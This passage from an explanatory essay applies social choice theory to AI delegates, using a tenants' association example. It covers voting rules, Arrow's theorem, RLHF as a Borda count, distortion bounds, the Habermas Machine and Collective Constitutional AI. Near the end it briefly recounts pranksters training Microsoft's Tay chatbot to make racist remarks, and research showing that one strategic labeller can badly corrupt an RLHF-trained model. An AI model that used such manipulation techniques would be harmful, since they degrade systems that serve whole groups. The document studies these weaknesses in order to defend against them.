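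Majority voting can account for stakes if votes have different weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that, in a choice between two options, a weighted majority vote maximises total utility if each person's weight is proportional to their stake. Between A and D, each repair or rent tenant has a stake of 4 points and each lift tenant has a stake of 5. A then wins by 220 to 195, the same 25-point margin as under the sum. The association would still have to compare different people's stakes.

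The philosopher John Broome takes a different view, as Nebel explains in a comment on an online essay about Harsanyi's theorem. He holds that we compare people's well-being by judging whether a benefit to one counts for more than a benefit to another, so we don't need to measure well-being before setting the weights. This suggests that the tenants should settle the weights by discussing particular cases, such as whether a lift for someone who can't manage the stairs matters more than a new boiler for someone else. A programmer who leaves every weight at 1 is also making a judgement of this kind, perhaps without realising it.

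The Nash product does not require this judgement, but it depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose each rent tenant can go to a tribunal if the talks fail and win a rent cut worth 6 points. D also gives them 6, so they gain nothing from it and its product falls to zero. B is now the only package from which everyone gains, so it wins, and the 30 rent tenants get their favourite because they need a deal least. This may be how hard bargainers would settle, but it is harder to defend as a fair way for neighbours to treat each other. The association could keep everyone's disagreement point at zero, but the rent tenants would then have little reason to stay in the negotiation.

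### Arrow's theorem

Rankings avoid the problem of comparing people's scores, but they run into a theorem that Arrow published in 1951. It considers rules that turn the members' rankings into a group ranking and imposes five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
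- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no member whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of x and y depends only on how members rank x against y.

If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Pairwise majority gives up social ordering, as the cycle between A, B and C showed. It produces no cycle for the tenants' original rankings because they meet a condition identified by the economist Amartya Sen. Under this condition, any three options include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks last. Among any three packages that include D, no tenant puts D last, and among A, B and C, no tenant puts B last. But an association can't count on rankings meeting this condition, and if it accepts only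 preferences that never produce cycles, it gives up unrestricted domain instead.

The Schulze method and the Borda count always produce a ranking, but they violate independence. Suppose the 15 lift tenants now prefer B to D but still prefer D to A, and nobody else changes their ranking. D loses 15 Borda points, and A now wins by 195 to 185, even though every tenant's preference between A and D is the same as before. Because of such violations, members can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, and Allan Gibbard proved that nearly every voting rule has this problem.

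The sum, the highest minimum and the Nash product fall outside Arrow's framework because they use scores. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way around the theorem. But the association then again has to compare people's scores or, with the Nash product, agree on a disagreement point. A group that makes many decisions together can also let each bloc win a share of them in proportion to its size, an option that Arrow's framework leaves out.

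### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what happens when people assign different ones. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

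A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed, equal weights will halve the cake, so each gets 20. Both would prefer a bet in which the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch and Russell proved that no robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27.

Their general result concerns policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be a Pareto improvement when each member judges by their own beliefs. After observing *o*, a delegate with such a policy picks the action *a* that maximises

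Σᵢ wᵢ · Pᵢ(o) · Eᵢ[Uᵢ | a, o]

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that member *i* originally gave to the observations, and Eᵢ is the expected utility according to that member's beliefs. Each member's weight therefore grows or shrinks according to how well they predicted what the delegate saw. If all members hold the same beliefs, Pᵢ(o) is the same for everyone and can be ignored, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

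Suppose two tenants share a delegate, and one puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 90 percent and the other at 10 percent. Their weights start at 0.5 each. If it rains, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Suppose each tenant then repeats their forecast for the next day. If it rains again, the ratio rises to 81 to 1. If it stays dry, the weights are equal again.

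Much smaller disagreements could change the outcome for the whole association. Suppose, for example, that the lift tenants had given the landlord an 80 percent chance of getting a bank loan and the others had given 50 percent. If the landlord then got the loan, the lift tenants' relative weight would rise to 1.6, well above the level of about 1.33 at which the sum switches from repairs to the mixed package.

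Members have reason to accept such a delegate because, before anything happens, they all expect to do better with it than with fixed weights. Critch and Russell hope that this would make people, companies and even rival nations more willing to share an AI system instead of racing to build their own. But the members can't all be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on social choice describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances of winning. Philosophers call this spurious unanimity, and it is a poor reason to hold the duel. Likewise, an observer who thought red and green equally likely would expect Alice and Bob to get 15 each from their bet, less than the 20 each they would get from halving the cake.

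The result also assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and, after considering them, still hold their own. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. Two business partners might satisfy it, but 100 tenants are unlikely to. The members must also still accept the arrangement after the bet is settled. A tenant whose weight has fallen to a ninth of her neighbour's has a strong reason to revoke the delegate's authority.

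For a tenants' association, it seems better to discuss the evidence, agree on one forecast and keep the weights fixed. The members would give up gains that each expects, but these come largely from betting against one another. A tenant doesn't gain a better claim to working heating by being right about the weather, or even the landlord's finances.

### When training picks the rule

A group can also end up with a rule that nobody chose. Developers often adapt language models to human wishes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the response they prefer from each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each response, and developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. An association could train its delegate this way on the tenants' choices between pairs of packages.

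Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that someone prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

The formula contains one set of scores, r, for everybody. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), when people disagree, these scores rank the options by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, given unlimited data and a reward model that is free to score each option separately. This is the Borda count in another form. It arises because the best-fitting scores make every option's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. The mathematics goes back to 1929, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF.

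If every tenant always chooses the package they scored higher, D wins 66.7 percent of its comparisons and A wins 65 percent. The trained delegate therefore ranks D above A, which applies the Borda count even though no tenant voted to use it. A routine step in preparing the data can reverse this. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects first replace the answers to each comparison with the majority's answer, treating disagreement as noise. The training then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule, and the delegate ranks A above D.

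The result also depends on which options people compare. If the landlord withdraws B before the tenants make their comparisons, A beats D by 140 Borda points to 130. A also beats D, by 295 to 245, if the landlord offers a second repair package that everyone ranks just below the first. A language model tends to produce such near-duplicates when it writes the options. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options that are similar to many others, but someone must still decide what counts as similar.

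In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) found that this sensitivity is common in realistic data. They showed that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count. They then estimated the preferences of political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. The comparisons were simulated from these estimates, so the figures don't measure how often the problem has affected deployed models.

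Pooled comparisons can help or harm a minority. In the tenants' example they favour the compromise, which gives the lift tenants 5 points instead of none. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The few who need the grant lose far more than the others gain, but a comparison records only which response a person prefers, not by how much.

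Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a way to detect such hidden disagreement by having the reward model learn a range of scores for each response. They tested it on data in which some people had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between responses explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when the two were mixed. An association could treat a drop like this as a warning that its members were applying different standards.

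Training can even break the weak Pareto condition, which all five rules in the tenants' example satisfy. A practical reward model can't score every option separately, because it has to generalise from features that the options share. Halpern and colleagues prove that such a model can rank y above x even if everyone prefers x, but they don't establish how often this happens.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

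In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the possible damage using distortion, a concept from voting theory. A method's distortion is the average utility of the best available option divided by the average utility of the option the method chooses, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means the group could end up with half the average utility it might have had. In the tenants' example, choosing D instead of A gives a ratio of 610/585, or about 1.04.

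Their model scales utilities from 0 to 1 and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each person separately, multiplying the difference in utility by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The Borda count, and therefore RLHF in its simplest form, has a distortion of at most the square of this number.

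| β | Chance of choosing a package that one scored a point higher (out of 10) | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people's answers become more reliable, because their mistakes carry information about how strongly they feel. People are more likely to choose the option they like less when the difference is small. At β = 1, the tenants' pooled comparisons would lead to A, the same choice as the sum, but at β = 5 they would lead to D.

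To prove the lower limit, Gölz and colleagues built a population in which a small minority cares intensely about one option, while everyone else slightly prefers the others. They balanced the two groups so that every option wins half its comparisons. The minority's option has by far the highest average utility, but no method can identify it from the data. Real groups are unlikely to be so finely balanced, so the bounds describe a worst case rather than a typical group.

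Training usually also keeps a model close to its original version. Gölz and colleagues showed that under this restriction the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, which is unrelated to the Nash product, still achieves the lowest possible bound on distortion. It looks for a way of responding, random if necessary, that no rival would beat on average in pairwise comparisons. With the tenants' original rankings, it would always choose A, the Condorcet winner. In the earlier cycle, it would choose A 50 percent of the time, C 30 percent and B 20 percent.

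Better information helps more directly. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to reveal the different types of preference in a population, if those types have a fairly simple structure. The group could then maximise any objective it chose. An association with 100 members can go further and ask everyone for scores, so it does not have to guess from anonymous choices how strongly they feel, though members may still use different scales.

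A trained delegate can also treat blocs differently when members can receive different outcomes. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method with the lowest possible bound on distortion for every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. The method serves different coffees to different people, so the tenants could use it for a menu of rent cuts and repairs inside each flat, but it couldn't help them decide whether to build a lift, which they would all share.

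## Turning written opinions into one set of instructions

The rules for combining votes and scores all need a list of options. If the tenants' association asks its members to write down what they want, it gets 100 paragraphs instead. One tenant wants the heating fixed before winter, another would give up new kitchens for a lift, and a third asks for a ground-floor flat for her mother. Someone has to turn these paragraphs into draft instructions before the tenants can vote, and whoever writes the drafts limits what the group can choose. If every draft is about repairs, tenants who want a lift can't vote for one, even if the vote itself is fair.

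A language model can write hundreds of drafts in minutes, but members won't read that many. Methods that combine written opinions therefore need to narrow down the drafts as well as write them.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The best-known system that does both is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a process that takes a group of about five people some 15 minutes per question:

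1. **Opinions.** Each participant privately writes 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. **Candidate statements.** A language model drafts 16 group statements from the opinions.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. **Selection.** The Schulze method, which compares chains of majority victories, picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
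5. **Critiques.** Each participant privately comments on the winning statement.
6. **Revision.** The machine uses the opinions, the first winner and the critiques to produce new statements in the same way. The participants rank these, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings.

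### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant the researchers had trained and promised a bonus for winning statements. People preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so a skilled one might have done better.

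Critiques improved the statements. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 percent of cases. They might have liked a text more just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran a further test in 50 groups. A machine wrote some new statements with the critiques and others without them, and people ranked the statements written with the critiques higher.

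The members of a group also moved closer to agreement. The researchers measured the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, which is 100 points when everyone agrees and 0 when the group is evenly split. This gap grew by about eight points on average. It didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, so the group statements themselves seem to have had an effect.

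To find out whose opinions the statements reflected, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers and located it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then treated the group statement's position, p, as a weighted average. In simplified form,

p = w·m + (1 − w)·M

where m and M are the average positions of the minority and the majority, and w is the minority's weight. The average minority made up 29 percent of its group. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority stands at 1 and the minority at 0, the revision moves the text from 0.71 to 0.64. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority.

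The participants themselves tended to move the other way, toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. The weight of 0.36 also describes a statement's wording rather than the result. For example, even if a third of the statement's sentences are about the lift, the landlord will still either build it or not.

### Objections and second thoughts

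*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examines where such a system could be unfair. The drafts can leave out a view, because the 2024 system did nothing to make them diverse beyond blocking exact repeats. The predicted rankings can be less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. Errors in these rankings matter because tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated election did the most to win people's endorsement.

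The experiments also used groups of only up to five. If the machine had to write statements that thousands of people would approve, it might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers. The 100 tenants could form ten virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table and then combine the ten into one, and tenants could check each layer. But if the 15 lift tenants were spread evenly, each table would have only one or two of them, and their request might be left out in the first round.

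Evidence from plain summaries suggests that this worry is justified. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on opinions from Americans. Summary quality rose until the models had about 100 opinions to read, then levelled off. With 1,000 opinions, the summaries were worse at covering the views of people who considered themselves in the minority than at covering other views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for an open question about AI. Randomly chosen groups of opinions showed a gap of at most 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the difference.

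In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to the selection rule, the Schulze method, because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. The minority's weight of 0.36 is an average over many groups, so it guarantees nothing to the minority in any one group. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects the insult.

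Their alternative is the proportional veto core, the set of options that no bloc has the right to block. A bloc with 15 percent of the members can block a text if they all prefer the same set of other texts to it, and that set makes up more than 85 percent of all the candidates. With 100 drafts, the lift tenants could block any draft that they all ranked below the same 86 others. In simulations, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of this standard. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly usually came close to it, but did worse when the researchers hadn't fitted them to the population.

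Other critics doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which doesn't require deliberation to aim at consensus. The paper concludes that endorsement is too weak a measure, because participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system has represented them. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, adds that people can agree on a conclusion without a shared understanding of the reasons for it. But Flechtner's evidence comes from discussions between AI agents, whereas the Habermas Machine starts from opinions that people write.

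For a tenants' association, the reasons matter less than how the delegate uses the text. Tessler and colleagues list neighbourhood associations among the most practical settings for AI mediation, but they intend its output as a proposal that people can still reject. They also accept statements of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Such a statement is a helpful agenda for a meeting, but a delegate given it as instructions would have to decide Y itself.

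### Public principles for one model

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) went further and turned public input into instructions that changed a model's behaviour. It used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns from a list of written principles, called a constitution, for choosing the better of two responses. Members of the public supplied the principles.

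The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, and used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They started with 21 statements of their own. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. For example, they counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything.

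Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers ranked each statement *s* by its group-aware consensus, the product of the agreement rates in all the groups:

GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s)

Suppose one of the two groups contains two thirds of the voters. If 98 percent of that group and 70 percent of the other support a statement, it has 89 percent support overall, but the product of the two groups' support rates is only 0.69. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups has less support overall but a higher product, 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included.

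The process was stricter than the kind of majority rule that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it, because with two groups a statement needed at least 72 percent support in each. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. If the 15 lift tenants voted like their neighbours on everything except the lift, the software might never identify them as a group.

Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers set the cut-off by taking the highest-ranked public statements until they also had 95. They merged similar statements by hand, so an idea gained no extra weight if many people had suggested it. Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

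About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, whereas Anthropic's focused more on what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public model's answers to political survey questions matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than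 the other model's, across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often refused to give an opinion.

These differences fit the constitutions, but nobody tested whether the model followed each principle, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) pointed out a year later. The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict. That may be tolerable for a general chatbot, but a tenants' delegate with the principles "get the best deal" and "be fair to everyone" would face a conflict as soon as the landlord offered package A.

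### Acceptable text and actionable text

A statement that nobody objects to may say too little to guide anyone. Low and colleagues examined this problem by applying ten ways of producing a group statement to the same ten deliberations on Habermolt, the platform where AI agents give opinions for their users.

They measured two qualities. For representativeness, a language model was given an agent's profile and opinion and judged which of two statements represented the agent better. One statement came from the method under test, and the other came from a single model call that was given all the opinions and wrote the majority's position. The model judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. The score is the share of these comparisons that the method won, so the single call scores 0.50 by definition.

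The judge scored each statement's actionability from 1 to 5. A pure principle gets 1, and a direction without specifics gets 2. A concrete measure missing an important detail gets 3. To get 4, a statement must specify who does what and include at least one binding detail, such as a deadline. A statement that reads like finished legislation gets 5.

Two small models, one from OpenAI's GPT family and one from Anthropic's Claude family, judged every statement.

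| Method | Representativeness (GPT judge) | Representativeness (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge) | Actionability (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements, Schulze method | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley-Terry formula | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| One model call | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model call, told to find the strongest position | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
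| One model call, told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 statements, agents rank them | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Four other methods | 0.13–0.23 | 0.11–0.42 | 1.8–1.9 | 1.2–1.5 |

No method came first on both measures. Low and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off. To be close to every agent's view, a statement must stay near what the agents already share, which makes it generic. If it names an institution or a deadline, some agents will reject it. Habermolt instructs agents to rank vague statements low, but the winning statements still averaged only 2.2 and 1.5 points for actionability.

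The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. With the GPT judge, the specific statements lost about three quarters of their comparisons. With the Claude judge, they won 87 percent, close to the 93 percent for Habermolt's own method, and were rated almost twice as actionable. If the Claude judge is right, a group gives up very little by being specific.

These data can't show which judge is closer to the users, because no user rated the statements. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared other language models' judgments of summaries with people's, and the correlation never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A smaller model trained on human ratings reached about 0.48. Judges' scores also depend on the instructions they are given. With an earlier version of the actionability scale, 95 percent of the scores from Low and colleagues' Claude judge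 were 2s.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Habermolt's agents had written and ranked their statements over several weeks, while the competing methods got one attempt. In the method closest to the Habermas Machine, one model writes the statements and the agents rank them. This method did badly, but its model had no special training, and no person ranked or criticised anything. Its low score is therefore weak evidence against the Habermas Machine, where real people did both.

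### Two briefs for the tenants

The tenants could face the same choice between two briefs.

**The vague brief:** "Negotiate improvements that make the building a better home for everyone, and treat all tenants fairly."

The specific brief reads, "Sign for package D if the landlord will start work by 1 March. Bring any other offer back to the members. If there is no agreement by 31 January, end the talks."

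All 100 tenants could endorse the vague brief, because each bloc can interpret it as supporting its favourite package. The specific brief would lose a majority vote to "Sign for package A", since the 55 repair tenants prefer A. But the vague brief only postpones that disagreement until the landlord makes an offer.

| The landlord's offer | Vague brief | Specific brief |
|---|---|---|
| A, starting next week | The delegate may sign because A has the highest total score, or refuse because A gives the lift tenants nothing | It asks the members |
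| D, starting on 1 February | It may sign, or hold out for A | It signs |
| D, starting in two years | It may sign or refuse | It asks the members |
| Repairs, plus ground-floor flats for tenants who can't manage the stairs | It may guess what the tenants would think | It asks the members |

If the delegate signs for A under the vague brief, the rent and lift tenants lose out, but none of them could say it broke its instructions. The outcome would depend on how the language model interprets "fairly", and could change if the association switched models.

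The specific brief could also lose the association a better offer. If the landlord offers D plus a month's free rent, the delegate still has to ask the members, and the landlord may withdraw the offer while they discuss it. The association could avoid this by letting the delegate accept any offer that is at least as good as D for every tenant. Earlier research on constitutions also suggests that general and specific instructions serve different purposes. *C3AI* recounts that training on a few general principles produced fairly harmless assistants, but specific principles were better at steering the details of their behaviour.

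Low and colleagues suggest combining methods by taking the most representative statement and having a model rewrite it to be more specific. The tenants would approve the vague brief, and a model would turn it into something like the specific one. The rewrite would contain everything they disagree about, so they would need to vote again before the delegate could use it.

The members could also vote on examples. Huang and colleagues observe that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it, and say they could have shown participants samples of a model's behaviour. The association could ask its members what the delegate should do with each of the four offers in the table. This would reveal the blocs' disagreement about the first offer while there was still time to change the brief.

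## When members gain by misreporting their preferences

So far, we have applied every rule to honest profiles. But members know that their answers affect the result, and some can get a package they like better by giving false ones. Under the Borda count, which awards points by rank, D beats A by 200 points to 195. Suppose six of the 55 repair tenants report the ranking A, C, D, B instead of their true one, A, D, B, C. D loses a point from each of them and falls to 194, so A wins. The six don't want a lift and rank C second only to push D down.

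Most of the other rules are no safer.

| Rule | Honest winner | Misreport | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | D | Six repair tenants rank D third | A |
| Sum of scores | A | Five rent tenants score D at 10 and A at 0 | D |
| Highest minimum | D | One rent tenant scores D at 0 | B |
| Nash product | D | One rent tenant scores D at 0 | B |
| Pairwise majority | A | None works | A |

Under pairwise majority, no tenant can gain by misreporting here, because 55 tenants rank A first and the rest can't outvote them. Some tenants could gain in the earlier cycle, where 40 ranked three packages A-B-C, 35 ranked them B-C-A and 25 ranked them C-A-B. The Schulze method picked A, the last choice of the 35. If those 35 report C-B-A instead, C beats both rivals by 60 to 40 and they get their second choice.

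Misreporting can also backfire. Suppose all 55 repair tenants report A, C, D, B, and all 30 rent tenants retaliate by moving A to last place, reporting B, D, C, A. The Borda totals are then 185 for C, 165 for A, 145 for D and 105 for B, so the building gets C, the lift, which is the true last choice of 85 tenants.

### What the theorems rule out

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to voting rules that turn rankings into a single winner without using chance, and under which at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one member is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or in at least one situation a member can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

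The theorem proves only that such situations exist. When D leads by five Borda points, no single tenant can change the winner. But if five tenants have already ranked D third, A and D are tied at 195 points, and a sixth tenant can decide the winner.

Gibbard's own theorem is broader, covering any procedure in which people's actions determine an outcome, including giving scores or talking to an AI interviewer. At least one of three things must be true: one person dictates the result, only two outcomes are possible, or people's best action sometimes depends on what others do. Gibbard later extended the result to procedures that use chance. One procedure that does reward honesty draws a single ballot at random and gives everyone that tenant's favourite. A would then have a 55 percent chance of winning, B 30 percent and C 15 percent. The expected total is 511 points, well below the 585 for D,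 which could never win because it is nobody's favourite.

Honest reporting is easier to secure when preferences have a simple structure. Suppose the tenants are choosing a temperature for the hallway, and each prefers temperatures closer to a personal ideal. If the association picks the median of the reported ideals, say 19 degrees, a tenant who wants 21 can't raise it by reporting 25, and reporting less than 19 could only move it further from 21. Packages of repairs, rent cuts and lifts don't fall on a single scale as temperatures do.

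### Training on strategic answers

The same problem affects delegates that learn from people's choices between pairs of options (RLHF). *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that one strategic person in a group of *k* can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, the manipulator disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

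They also showed that a method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible total welfare, because it must behave like a dictatorship or consider only two options. The loss in the tenants' example is smaller than in the worst case, but a dictator from the lift bloc would still choose C, which is worth 180 points instead of 610.

As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates how much weight each person puts on each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person makes more comparisons, but this guarantee assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently. A landlord's fixed budget violates this assumption, since money spent on repairs isn't available for rent cuts.

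*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes another training method that limits the gain from misreporting without eliminating it. A bloc that cares only about how likely the model is to choose its favourite does best to name that favourite first. The tenants also care about their second choices, so this result doesn't cover them.

### Learning from what people do

A delegate could watch how people act instead of asking them what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that serves several people without knowing their payoffs. In the version analysed, each person first does some work, then the machine infers everyone's payoffs from their actions and acts to maximise their total payoff.

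Gibbard's theorem applies here too, because people can act as if they like something more than they do. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people demonstrating their tastes on a grid of 30 squares. One of them did best by acting naturally when their tastes were similar, but did better with a misleading demonstration when their tastes conflicted. The 2020 paper with Critch also showed that a computer can find such demonstrations quickly, so the difficulty of calculating them offers little protection.

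The proposed remedy is a "collegial" mechanism, in which people earn enough of their reward through their own actions that misleading the machine costs them more than it gains. Person *i* chooses an action *a* to maximise

β · Rᵢ(a) + E[Rᵢ(machine's action)]

where Rᵢ is the person's reward and β is the importance of their own action relative to the machine's. Let M be the highest possible reward and γ the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. A misleading action costs at least βγ, and the most it can gain through the machine is M. Honesty is therefore always best if

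β > M/γ

If rewards are whole numbers, the gap is at least 1 and β > M is enough.

For the tenants, M is 10 and γ is 4, because the repair and rent tenants prefer their favourite to D by 4 points. β must therefore exceed 2.5, so if each tenant could first try out a package, the trial would have to matter more than 2.5 times as much as the final deal. A month's trial before a deal that lasts for years would matter far less than that. As Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues note, people's own actions carry less weight the more often the machine acts afterwards. Some options, such as installing a lift, can't be tried individually at all.

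A smaller β can still help. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues calculated that when three people vote on three options, a third of possible preferences give a voter reason to respond strategically if β is 0, but only a ninth do if β is 1.

Honest actions may also reveal too little. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it, just as no tenant would choose D. To learn about second choices, the researchers designed a version in which the machine lets people act repeatedly but rewards each choice only once, so people choose their favorite option first, then their second favorite, and so on. This version's distortion, or worst-case loss of welfare, grows no faster than roughly √(m log m), where *m* is the number of options.

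Fickinger, Critch and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. That is plausible, but the pranksters also succeeded by sending huge numbers of messages, which the mechanism wasn't mainly designed to stop.

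### Choosing how much to reveal

Members can influence a result without lying, simply by withholding information. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models two people, Alice and Bob, who each decide how much to tell an AI representative. Each representative starts with a default view μ of what people usually want. If a member's true preference is θ and they reveal a share α of it, the representative expresses, on average,

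λ(α)θ + (1 − λ(α))μ

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as α does. The group's decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Each member wants to minimise the squared distance between the decision and their own preference, plus the cost of communicating.

The paper's numerical version sets λ(α) to α and the cost to −ln(1 − α). Suppose the default is 0 and Alice's preference is 3.

| Bob's preference | Share each reveals | Decision by representatives | Decision in person |
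|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (opposed to Alice) | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (same as Alice) | 67% | 2 | 3 |

Each member reveals more when the two disagree, to stop the other from pulling the decision away. When they agree, each relies partly on the other to do the explaining, so the result falls short of what both want. Taking part in person would give them exactly 3, but it would take time. In this case, representatives leave the pair better off overall only if taking part would mean a loss of more than about 2.1 units for each of them, on the same scale as the other losses.

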